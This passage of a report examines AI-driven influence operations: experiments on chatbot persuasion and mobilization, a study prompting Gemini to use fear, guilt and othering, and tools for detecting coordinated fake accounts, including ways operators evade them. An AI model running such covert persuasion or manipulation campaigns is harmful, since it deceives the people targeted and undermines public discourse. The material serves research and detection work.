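The groups behind these campaigns may be real. Suppose residents join an app to stop the sale of the factory site. Each knows that the others joined for the same reason, and each posts partly because the others will. They come close to meeting Bratman's conditions for a shared intention, even if they wrote none of the posts themselves. On Gilbert's view, signing up where others can see it might also commit them jointly. But someone who posts only for a reward does not share the intention to stop the sale. If the app hides who runs it, even sincere participants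 may be wrong about whose plan they are carrying out.

The audience is deceived about whether the posts are independent. A hundred residents seem to have made up their own minds, but one organiser chose the subject, the argument and the timing. Because each participant approved a post, the posts are better evidence of public opinion than those of a hundred fake accounts, but weaker evidence than a hundred opinions formed separately.

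Kunst and colleagues consider whether participants are proxies for a hidden organiser or more like members of a trade union, who pool their influence because each has little alone. The union comparison is somewhat persuasive. Local campaigners may have no other way to compete with paid advertising, and people who find writing hard may welcome help. Under an authoritarian government, an app could release thousands of critical posts at once, so that nobody has to risk going first. In Granovetter's terms, people with high thresholds could then act together without waiting for a cascade.

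Kunst and colleagues think the union comparison holds only if poor groups can use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones, participants can find out who is behind an instruction and who pays for it, participants can substantially rewrite the text, and the organiser is publicly accountable. They conclude that the commercial systems meet none of these conditions. This conclusion relies partly on companies' marketing and a few investigations, so it may not apply to every such tool. A union that sends its members a draft letter to their councillors would meet most of the conditions. Councillors who receive fifty similar letters can also tell that someone organised them, but varying the wording for each person hides this.

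Cyborg propaganda could also bring out a crowd that lasts longer than one built on fake accounts, because a resident who posts "I'm in" at an app's suggestion can still come to the gates on Saturday. If these residents do come, the crowd will be as large as it looked online, and cautious people who were counting on them will have no reason to go home. Residents who post for a reward and stay home add no more to the crowd than fake accounts do.

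## When AI persuades people, do facts or feelings do the work?

The accounts in Ruth's chat tried to win her over with memories of the canteen and questions about her knee. If the operator mainly wanted to change her opinion of the council, the largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that a chatbot with plenty of facts about the sale would have done better. These experiments are the strongest evidence against the view that influence operations work mainly through emotion and identity. But facts lose their advantage when researchers measure what people do rather than what they think, and hardly anyone has tested persuasion by what seems to be a whole group.

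### Changing opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference between these final ratings and those of a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation.

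The model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. Telling it only to be as persuasive as it could moved agreement by 8.3 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved agreement by 10.6 points. Two methods that rely more on values and personal experience did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them.

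The researchers assigned the model's instructions at random, so the instructions must have caused the difference. They also counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could rate. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. The researchers did not assign the number of claims directly, so this finding is a correlation. A model that makes more claims may also sound more expert or leave people less time to think of objections.

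A "fact" in this research is a claim that someone could check, whether or not it is true. About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate overall, but telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instruction would move opinions by 15.9 points and get about 30 per cent of its claims wrong. The errors do not seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, 2025). The errors probably increased because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

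Giving the model personal details such as age and political views made it less than half a point more persuasive. This is evidence against psychological profiles like GoLaxy's having a large effect on people's opinions, though the researchers did not test details as intimate as a bad knee. Operators also don't need the largest model. A small open model was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o after the researchers trained software to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

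Facts also seem to have worked in election campaigns. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, or in the 2025 Canadian or Polish elections. The conversations changed people's preferences more than Lin and colleagues would have expected from traditional video adverts. The models mostly used relevant facts and evidence, and seldom used sophisticated psychological techniques. In all three countries, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

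Even people with unusual and strongly held beliefs can respond to a chatbot's arguments. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) summarises the results: after three rounds, belief had fallen by 19.4 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent in a comparison group, and it was no higher two months later. Unlike a leaflet, a model can respond to each person's reasons. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories. Written messages from language models can also persuade people on policy issues, as Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Nature Communications*, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations were 41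 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single message.

### Beating the debaters

Fluency and friendliness might explain these results as well as facts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters could choose the issues and prepare in advance, and were offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

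The researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half over each one, whereas the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made far fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to how strongly participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

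Slowing the AI changed several things at once, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of facts. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, but they also felt about 7 points less understood by it. The human persuaders provide some further evidence, since those who said they relied more on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But they chose their own methods, so this comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment.

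Facts and feelings are also hard to separate within a conversation. "The council turned down an offer that would have saved two hundred jobs" is a checkable claim that would make many residents furious, and a model told to use facts may well produce ones that upset people. Counting claims therefore does not measure how much of their effect came from anger. Still, in the experiments, models told to use facts were more persuasive than models told to use any of several techniques that appeal to values or personal experience, at least when one person talked to one chatbot about policy.

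Most of the change faded, but some lasted for months. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third remained after more than a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An operator who wanted a lasting change of opinion would probably have to keep talking to people, which accounts that keep the same identity over time could do.

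### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, in which a chatbot's effects on people's opinions did not match its effects on their actions. The chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or the treatment of pigs. Signing required opening a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates. People who talked to the persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a comparison group in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

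The first experiment tested each of five models in three kinds of conversation. Across these 15 conditions, the increase in support for a petition had no detectable relation to the increase in signing. Chatbots instructed to give facts about the issue increased support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for those given other instructions, but both raised signing by similar amounts (12 and 13 points). People who felt they had learned more changed their opinions more, but they were no more likely to sign.

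In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. One tried to stir empathy and moral outrage with vivid images of injustice. Another, which they called identity labelling, encouraged participants to see themselves as people who act on their values. A third asked them to plan when, where and how they would act, and a fourth led them from small commitments to a definite pledge. A combined strategy let the model use any of the methods.

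| Strategy | Extra people who signed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any mixture of the methods | 23.7 |
| A concrete plan | 21.2 |
| Step-by-step commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The emotional and identity strategies came between the last two rows. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, which gives some support to the idea that action depends on something other than information. But facts still had most of the effect of the best strategy, and the strategies did not differ much overall. The two most effective single methods were also fairly unemotional, and an operator could imitate them by asking Ruth which bus she will catch and whether she has a thermos.

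Identity labelling is a poor test of appeals to a group as well, because the labels only described what sort of person someone was. Telling Ruth that she belongs to the factory families also identifies the people she belongs with.

Persuasion and mobilization seem to work on different people. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support a petition, but increased signing mostly among people who already did. Ruth already wants the factory to reopen, so a chatbot might get her to sign something without changing her views. This fits the view that influence operations can get people to act without changing their opinions. The Houston counter-protest was only weak evidence for that view. The new evidence is stronger because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random and watched what they did.

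Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or a professional fundraiser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than a comparison group, while those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI had instructions to explain what donations achieve, but the study does not establish that facts made it more persuasive. The researchers tested no other AI strategy, and participants rated the AI higher than the fundraisers on emotional appeal as well as information. When people got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

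All of these actions were easy, and people could take them alone within minutes of the conversation. Joining a march takes longer and depends on what other people do.

### Appeals to fear, guilt and belonging

Google DeepMind researchers looked more directly at emotional pressure in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They studied 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India who made decisions about public policy, money or health. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy. Others read cards that argued for one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, pressure to conform, and "othering" (portraying a group as alien or bad). The other version had the same goal but no instruction to manipulate.

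In conversations about policy, the first version used at least one of these tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 8.8 per cent for the second. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly. The results for money were partly different, since the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening a view that people already held.

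Akbulut and colleagues also found that people exposed to appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while people exposed to othering were more likely to. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt when it is already failing to persuade someone. The researchers did not correct for the number of relationships they tested, so some could be due to chance. If the othering result is real, it suggests that hostility towards outsiders persuades better than fear or guilt.

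Jeboda and colleagues tested group identity in an experiment in which 658 non-Latino White Americans talked to GPT-4o for five rounds. The chatbot argued to some that Latin American immigrants and other US residents were all one group, to others that immigrants could be both Latin American and American, and to others that the two groups were separate and perhaps incompatible. A comparison group discussed technology.

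Both friendly versions made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The version about two identities also made them more likely to see immigrants as having both. The hostile version changed none of the three measures of how people saw the groups. That result is mildly reassuring, because an operator who wanted to divide a town would use the hostile version. It also fits poorly with the correlation for othering, but it is better evidence about cause because the versions were randomly assigned.

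The chatbot changed how people classified immigrants but did not clearly change what they did to help them. At the end, participants could leave an email address to hear from up to three organisations that help immigrants, and they signed up for about 0.25 on average. None of the conversations significantly changed that number. People in the "one group" version said they were more willing to act, but the overall test across the four groups was not significant.

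Still, this study tested identity *arguments*. The researchers told the chatbot to rely on reasoning instead of emotional appeals, and participants got five replies of about 150 words. An operator who wants former workers to see themselves as "gate families" can pose as former workers and repeat the phrase for months.

Emotion may persuade people partly by making bad arguments harder to recognise. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), researchers used language models to rewrite flawed arguments in emotional language, with methods chosen to preserve the reasoning. The emotional framing made people worse at detecting the flaws. This is close to the experiment needed to show that emotion itself persuades, because it varies the feeling in a message and holds the argument constant. But people can miss a flaw in an argument without being persuaded by it, and the study did not test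 whether anyone acted on what they read.

Who delivers the message may matter more than its tone. In a 1990 version of the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people hear others give wrong answers before giving their own, 58 per cent of participants conformed when the others belonged to their own group, compared with 8 per cent when they belonged to a different one. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which describes this result, also cites evidence that people discount outsiders' judgements even on tasks where the outsiders are more accurate. None of the large experiments on AI persuasion compared a chatbot that posed as a member of the participant's own group with one that did not, so they did not test the disguise that operators depend on.

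### Radicalising a chatbot

Some researchers avoid the cost and ethical problems of experiments on people by using AI in their place. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, gave language models 3,309 personas based on real people's answers to an American survey. A second model talked to each persona for 30 turns and tried to make one of its beliefs more extreme. It used one of seven tactics, or chose its own approach:

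- stirring strong emotions
- offering emotional support
- telling the persona that its belief mattered and that it had the power to act
- agreeing with it
- flattering it
- criticising its opponents
- making claims without regard to evidence

Every few turns, the researchers asked the persona how important the belief was, how it felt about people who disagreed, and how much money and time it would give. They also asked whether it would support violent protest or fight in a war for the belief. All the tactics worked better than a neutral conversation, but none was best on every measure. Strengthening a belief the persona already cared about had more effect than promoting one it thought unimportant.

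That last result resembles the finding that chatbots mobilize existing supporters, but Seckin and colleagues warn against counting it as confirmation because AI agents are not models of humans. A persona can promise ten hours a week, but it has no time to give. The beliefs the agents called important included the claim that time outdoors is good for people, and probably few real people would become more willing to go to war over that.

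The main results also came from a single small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, although two other models behaved similarly. Rewording the question about war changed the answers, perhaps because some wordings triggered the model's safety training. Some agents replied that they were neutral AI systems without feelings or money. Others mixed up who the opponents were and criticised the belief they were supposed to promote. Seckin and colleagues found that related beliefs also became more extreme while unimportant ones hardly changed, so the personas were not just agreeing with everything. But a model could produce that pattern by predicting what such a character would say next. The experiment is useful evidence about AI agents that act on people's behalf, which an operator might also try to influence, but it cannot show whether flattery or facts would work better on Ruth.

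### The group that was missing

Nearly all of these experiments put one person in a conversation with one chatbot. Early research had a similar focus. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defined AI persuasion as a process in which AI systems change their users' beliefs, although it also warned that automated accounts could make ideas seem more popular than they are. Researchers who follow this definition will measure opinions about policies and candidates, but not whether participants think their neighbours agree with them or expect a large turnout at an event.

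Participants also usually knew that they were talking to a machine, and in the election experiments they knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have made them more cautious, so the results might underestimate how persuasive a hidden chatbot could be. But knowing could also make the chatbot more persuasive, since people often think of machines as objective. Jeboda and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed more with an unwelcome story about immigration when a chatbot delivered it than when they read it on a news website. A chatbot that poses as a former colleague loses that apparent neutrality but gains whatever trust people place in colleagues. Experiments in which people know they are talking to a machine can't show the net effect of hiding it.

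The researchers also paid people for their attention. The conversations with debaters and AI lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing the sale of a factory site with a stranger. Akbulut and colleagues say that their study only partly addresses the manipulation of groups and did not test AI as a tool for producing campaign material. The Russian accounts of 2016 mostly reached people through posts they could scroll past, and the experiment that reranked feeds on X came closer to those conditions.

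A few smaller experiments do include something like a group. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people each joined a group chat with three AI agents for four rounds. In one version, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, one disagreed and two agreed. In a third, the two that agreed switched to disagreeing, one after the other.

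On factual questions, unanimous disagreement changed people's opinions fastest and most, while having supporters gradually change sides made people more confident later. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Some participants noticed that the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, suspected that they were working together, and became more confident in their own view. Lee and Lee conclude that agreement among agents influences people independently of what the agents say, but their design does not quite show this, because participants with three opponents also read more opposing arguments than participants with one.

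In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants listened to an AI persuader alongside a second AI, which either came to agree with the persuader or held out. In some versions, the participant and the second AI had a friendly chat first. The researchers report that people tended to follow the AI listener when it gave in. An operator could stage the same scene in Ruth's chat by having one account raise her doubts about the march and another answer them.

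These studies complicate the role of facts, because if people follow a unanimous group more readily on factual questions than on questions of value, they are probably treating agreement as evidence. A fake crowd would then work partly as information, much as the claims in the large experiments did. "Fifty people from your street are coming" is a checkable claim, and it might matter more to Ruth than any claim about the council's finances, because she stays at home if she expects a small turnout. On this interpretation, the persuasion experiments are compatible with the idea that operators target beliefs about the group. They give a reason to think such beliefs matter, but they tested claims about policy, not about other people.

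The results do count against a stronger version of the theory, in which persuasion depends almost entirely on emotion and facts hardly matter. That version is false for one-to-one conversations about policy. Nobody knows whether it is true for a group that has spent months grieving together over a closed factory, because no experiment has created such a group. The nearest study, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, recruited 127 people from Chinese universities to agree on descriptions of abstract shapes, a task that gave them no reason to be angry.

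To test an operator's method properly, researchers would have to vary the number of fake neighbours and the emotion in their messages separately, keep the factual claims the same, and count who turned up. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) uses part of this design. It places people and AI in a network of 25 positions, where each can revise an opinion after reading their neighbours' opinions without being told which neighbours are AI. The researchers deliberately avoided highly divisive political questions, which is sensible for a first experiment, but an operator would start with those questions.

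## What can detection look for when the messages are not false?

If a moderator opened the factory town's forty fake accounts one at a time, each would look like a resident who missed the factory. To find the operation, the moderator would have to compare the accounts with each other, look at how each has behaved over time, or study what the posts encourage people to feel and do. Researchers have built tools for all three. The tools' main weakness is that real people who campaign together can look much like an operation, and platforms have far more real users than fake ones.

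### Why checking single messages fails

Automated fact-checking has had trouble even with false claims. In *Beyond Disinformation*, a survey of detection methods, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) report that systems that compare claims with written evidence scored about 74 per cent on a standard test and 49 per cent on real news. Newer language models may do better, but even a perfect fact-checker could not rate a post about Christmas lights that makes no factual claim.

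A message can also mislead by what it leads readers to infer. *The Problem of Disinformation* (2024), an article in the journal Social Epistemology, illustrates this with a sentence from the philosopher Paul Grice: "he is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave". The speaker implies that all Englishmen are brave without saying so. In the factory town, an operator could post that the council met the warehouse company on Tuesday and that a councillor bought a new car on Friday. Both statements might be true, and readers would infer a bribe. A fact-checker would have to rate a claim that nobody had made. A careful reader could still notice that the post gives too little detail to support the suspicion it raises. But checking for such gaps does not help with posts that express only grief or loyalty, because they do not lead readers to a false conclusion about the council.

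Software that detects AI-written text judges one message at a time and is unreliable on short posts in several languages, according to *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulated version of Telegram for testing detection methods. The post about the Christmas lights is only 19 words long. Even perfect detection of AI text would not identify operations, because some real residents use a language model to tidy up their posts, and volunteers in cyborg propaganda post AI-written messages under their own names. The Internet Research Agency's staff wrote their posts without AI.

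### Falsehood, coordination and harm

*The Problem of Disinformation* separates three kinds of investigation that people often confuse. In an epistemic investigation, researchers check whether a claim is false. In a behavioural one, they look for people coordinating to spread it, and in a security one, they assess whether its spread could do harm.

Operation Mincemeat, a British deception of 1943, meets all three tests because it used false information, was organised, and harmed the side that believed it. British intelligence dressed a corpse as an officer, chained a briefcase of fake invasion plans to it and arranged for it to wash up on the Spanish coast. The Germans believed the plans and moved troops in response.

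Modern cases are rarely so clear. During the Covid-19 pandemic, groups with opposing views about vaccines each coordinated their messages to some extent. At least one side was spreading mistaken claims, but that does not show that either side meant to deceive. In the factory town, a behavioural investigation would find the operation, but an epistemic investigation of the posts might find nothing. The result of a security investigation would depend on what happened at the gates and on whether the investigators thought a protest against the council was harmful.

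The article warns that analysts who look for harm first may end up treating accurate but inconvenient information as disinformation. An institution may also deserve to lose people's trust. Looking for coordination avoids some of this danger, but it is not always neutral. For example, researchers have proposed looking for clusters of accounts that all question established facts, which assumes that someone has already settled what the facts are.

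### Strategic misrepresentation

Malkamäki and colleagues want to replace "disinformation" with a broader term, strategic misrepresentation. They mean a deliberate, undisclosed distortion of the picture that a social network would otherwise give of what people say and think. Analysts judge a campaign on four dimensions:

- **Content:** whether the posts show no real effort to be accurate, which covers selective and misleading material as well as false claims.
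- **Actors:** whether the accounts hide who runs them or what they are for.
- **Process:** whether the accounts coordinate in a way that a spontaneous crowd would not.
- **Covertness:** whether the people responsible have kept any of this from other users.

Malkamäki and colleagues list 14 combinations and estimate how likely each is to be strategic. They choose "unlikely" whenever the people responsible are open about what they are doing, even when a security agency announces an experiment with fake accounts and misleading posts. The table gives five of the combinations in which the people responsible conceal what they are doing.

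| What is distorted and concealed | Strategic? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Possibly | An influencer posts manipulated images |
| Actors | Possibly | Someone uses a second account to play the other side of an argument |
| Process | Likely | Members of one online community swamp another's poll |
| Actors and process | Likely | A network of bots poses as many different people |
| Content, actors and process | Definitely | Bots post careless claims and pose as a grassroots movement |

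The forty accounts belong in the fourth row, so Malkamäki and colleagues would call them "likely" to be strategic even if every statement about the factory were true. They give concealed coordination more weight than concealed problems with content, partly because careless claims are common in ordinary political talk.

The labels are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has measured how often each combination is actually an operation. The scheme also treats each dimension as a yes-or-no question and sets no threshold for how many fake accounts in a mostly real crowd would count as a distortion. Covertness is the hardest dimension to judge, and Malkamäki and colleagues do not propose software for it. People who live under repressive governments have good reasons to hide their names, so the scheme separates anonymity from pretending to be someone else.

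### Finding accounts that act together

To look for coordination, researchers often build a latent coordination network, which connects accounts that behave alike even if they never interact. They assume that genuine users show some individuality, so a group of accounts with very little of it may be under common control. Malkamäki and colleagues describe the usual steps:

1. Record what each account did, such as which links it shared, which hashtags it used and which posts it passed on.
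2. Give more weight to actions that few accounts took and to actions that an account repeated.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, and connect the similar ones.
4. Remove weak connections, which could be due to chance.
5. Look for tightly connected clusters, and for central accounts that may be directing the others.

The weighting in step 2 protects neighbours who share the same local news. Suppose 1,000 accounts post in the town's groups, and 500 of them share the newspaper's story about the sale while five share an obscure blog post. A common formula weights each link by the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. The newspaper story gets a weight of ln(1,000/500), or about 0.7, and the blog post gets ln(1,000/5), or about 5.3. Ruth shares the newspaper story and a recipe that four other people shared, which also gets a weight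 of 5.3. An operator's account shares the newspaper story and the blog post. Researchers can compare the two accounts by cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical behaviour. Ruth and the operator's account would score 0.5 if every link counted equally, but they score 0.02 with the weights. Two of the operator's accounts that share both the newspaper story and the blog post score 1.

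Many researchers count a shared action only if the accounts took it at nearly the same time. One way to choose the time limit is to take the fastest-spreading 10 per cent of posts and find the median time to reach half their total shares. If the limit is too short, researchers miss coordination, and if it is too long, they pick up coincidences. Dividing the data into fixed periods can also lose up to half the connections, because two accounts may act a minute apart on either side of a boundary. The cut-off in step 4 is often arbitrary too, so whether an account looks suspicious can depend on which of several reasonable choices the researchers made.

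Operators can adapt too. Coordinated accounts already vary the gaps between their posts and imitate the language of real communities, according to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026). Language models can also paraphrase or translate every post at almost no cost, which makes copied wording rare, according to *TeleTwin*. If the accounts also avoid sharing the same links and hashtags, little of the usual evidence of coordination remains.

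Researchers can compare the meanings of posts instead of their words, using software that converts each post into a list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) applies this idea to sets of messages, looking for similar meanings, repeated rhetoric, a narrow range of language and bursts of posts around major events. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the campaign's agents wrote similar posts and mostly passed on one another's, so AI campaigns may leave detectable patterns, at least when nobody has told the agents to hide them.

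But comparing meanings makes it easier to mistake real people for an operation. If the newspaper prints a photograph of the empty canteen, hundreds of residents may write that evening that they miss the place. Their posts will be close in meaning and in time, and many will share the same link. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) makes the general point that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation. When coordination software finds people who act alike, an investigator still has to find out why they do.

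### Reading an account's history

An account's history can reveal that it is fake even if its latest posts seem genuine. Creating accounts is expensive, so companies that sell fake engagement often give old accounts new names and personalities, as Malkamäki and colleagues describe. If an account that reminisces about the factory as a local resident spent the previous two years promoting cryptocurrency in another language, an investigator has good reason to look further. Some methods turn each account's actions into a string of symbols, like DNA, and search for repeated or matching sequences.

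An account's history can also mislead. A real person who has just lost a job may start posting about politics for the first time, and a patient operator can give a fake account a believable past. One network of bots posted random quotations from *Star Wars* at a natural-looking rate. Such networks can go unnoticed for years, and their owners could later use them for politics.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Troll*, trained language models to detect troll accounts from their posts over time. They used 358 accounts that Twitter had removed, from two Russian campaigns and one Chinese campaign, and about 3,700 accounts of other users. The system has four parts. One analyses how posts express judgements and emotions about particular targets, another detects propaganda in general, a third identifies techniques such as loaded words or claims that everyone agrees, and the fourth learns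 directly from the troll examples. The system combines their results and highlights the words that influenced its decision so that a person can review it.

Tian and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged accounts that really are trolls (precision) with the share of trolls that the system flags (recall). A perfect score is 1. The full version of X-Troll scored 0.885. With only five labelled examples to learn from, its best score was 0.717, compared with 0.618 for GPT-4. The five-example score is probably a better guide to how the system would handle a new campaign, because the three campaigns used language differently. The part that identifies propaganda techniques mattered most for the Russian campaign against NATO, while the part that analyses judgements and emotions mattered most for the Internet Research Agency.

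These figures probably also overstate the system's performance, because about one account in eleven in the data was a troll, far more than on most platforms. The campaigns also date from before operators could easily use language models. In one error, X-Troll flagged a real user who had written about world politics in abstract terms, including the phrase "human civilization". In the factory town, a system that looks for propaganda techniques might make the opposite error and miss a fake resident who writes about Christmas lights and asks after Ruth's knee, because the account uses no loaded words and attacks nobody.

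### Language about action, belonging and fear

Other tools are built to identify what a post is meant to do. Pera and Aiello trained classifiers that first pick out posts expressing participation in collective action, then sort them by type, such as calls to act and statements of intent.

Pera and Aiello tested the first stage on 809 Reddit comments, of which 209 expressed participation. Their preferred model, which is small and fast, found 60 per cent of the 209. It also flagged 27 per cent of the other comments, so only 44 per cent of its flags were correct. Its F1 score was 0.65 with both categories weighted equally and 0.71 with them weighted by size. On the whole two-stage task, the small model scored 0.44 and the best larger model 0.52. The larger model scored 0.64 on calls to act and 0.29 on stated intentions, though the test contained only 11 of the latter. These results suggest that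 software would find a call to act such as "Saturday, ten o'clock, at the gates" more easily than a stated intention such as "I'm in". Newer models would probably do better.

Detecting calls to action with perfect accuracy would still not separate influence operations from real movements, because real organisers also make such calls. When Pera and Aiello applied the small model to 1.4 million Reddit comments, it found more participation in communities whose members were mostly women, older or left-leaning. Some of that may reflect real differences, but the training data came from forums about activism and rights and may lean left. A platform that treated this language as a warning sign would investigate those communities most.

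Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group, leader or idea. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I am one with my country". Wright, An and Ahn (2025), in *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, tried to measure it from writing alone, on the idea that people who feel fused with a group use words for themselves and for the group almost interchangeably. In "They betrayed us", the software hides "us" and uses a language model to calculate the probability of "me" in the gap. In "I won't forget", it hides "I" and calculates the probability of "we". If the average scores in the two directions are *a* and *b*, the combined score is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A writer must show the overlap in both directions to score highly. For example, if *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.2, the combined score is 0.3, below their ordinary average of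 0.4. The software also measures how easily family words could replace group words, and combines all this with other features of the text.

In a test on essays by Americans about their country, religion or university, the software's scores correlated at 0.63 with the questionnaire. When it sorted writers into low, medium and high fusion, its F1 score was 0.66. On a subset of essays about universities, versions of the software scored 0.51 and 0.56, compared with 0.46 for the only human rater. *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (Wright, Lane and Shults, 2026) reports weaker correlations, from 0.31 to 0.55, for people in Britain and Singapore who wrote or talked about their religion. The largest written sample had 58 answers, and the largest interview sample had 109 excerpts. Very short answers, such as "i like jesus so i am converted",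 had to be left out because they gave the software too little text to analyze, and many social media posts are that short.

A high score is also hard to interpret. In the factory town, the highest scores might belong to people who had worked at the factory for thirty years. Wright, An and Ahn point out that fusion can lead people to cooperate and help others, and that in peaceful conditions it is associated with more trust in outsiders. They warn that authoritarian governments could use the score to single out vulnerable people.

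Fear speech presents a group or institution as a threat to a community's culture, society or existence. Because it does not require insults, it can look more civil than hate speech and get past moderators. *From Emotion to Expression* (Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner, 2026) gives the example "Refugees are going to destroy our country again". By adding "again", the writer takes for granted that refugees have destroyed the country before. An operator in the factory town could write that the council is about to sell the workers out "again".

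Software for detecting fear speech is at an early stage because researchers have few suitably labelled examples to train it on. They also have to infer from the words whether a writer meant to frighten readers, and it is even harder to find out whether readers were frightened. Shankaran and colleagues note that campaigns against smoking and drunk driving use fear too. Some threats are real, and a resident who warns that the warehouse will bring heavy lorries past the school may be right.

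### Labelling moves that build or break groups

The BEND scheme, which the computer scientist Kathleen Carley developed with colleagues, comes closest to Hyska's idea that propaganda makes and breaks groups. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025) lists 16 labels for what an operator may be doing. Eight concern the structure of communities, with four for building groups up (build, bridge, boost, back) and four for breaking them down (negate, neutralize, narrow, neglect). The other eight concern stories, with four aimed at positive feelings (excite, engage, explain, enhance) and four at negative ones (dismay, distort, dismiss, distract). Of the 16, only "distort" suggests misleading content.

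The labels fit the factory town well. Accounts that draw former workers into a chat are building a group, and accounts that bring them together with shopkeepers angry about parking are bridging two groups. Persuading the workers to stop talking to newcomers would narrow their group. Researchers have applied BEND to Twitter discussions of Covid-19 vaccines, Chinese state media and Russian-aligned bots during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. However, the original formulas for measuring the moves are proprietary, so they are hard for other researchers to check.

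Most of the same labels would apply to a union organiser. BEND is therefore more useful after researchers have found evidence of coordination. *Using Network Analysis on Twitter Data to Identify Threats* (2021), a study of Indonesian activism, describes such a case. The researchers noticed 3,591 hashtags made of random characters, 94 per cent of which appeared only once. The accounts that used them were unusually well connected to each other and posted thousands of slight variations on the same messages, which appealed to Islamic values and urged people to reject a bill or sympathise with the idea of an Islamic state. The researchers then used BEND to classify the accounts' behaviour, and labelled their mentions of one another "build". Without the odd hashtags, the appeal to religion would have been weak evidence of coordination, because many sincere Muslims might have opposed the bill for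 the same reasons.

### How often would an alarm be right?

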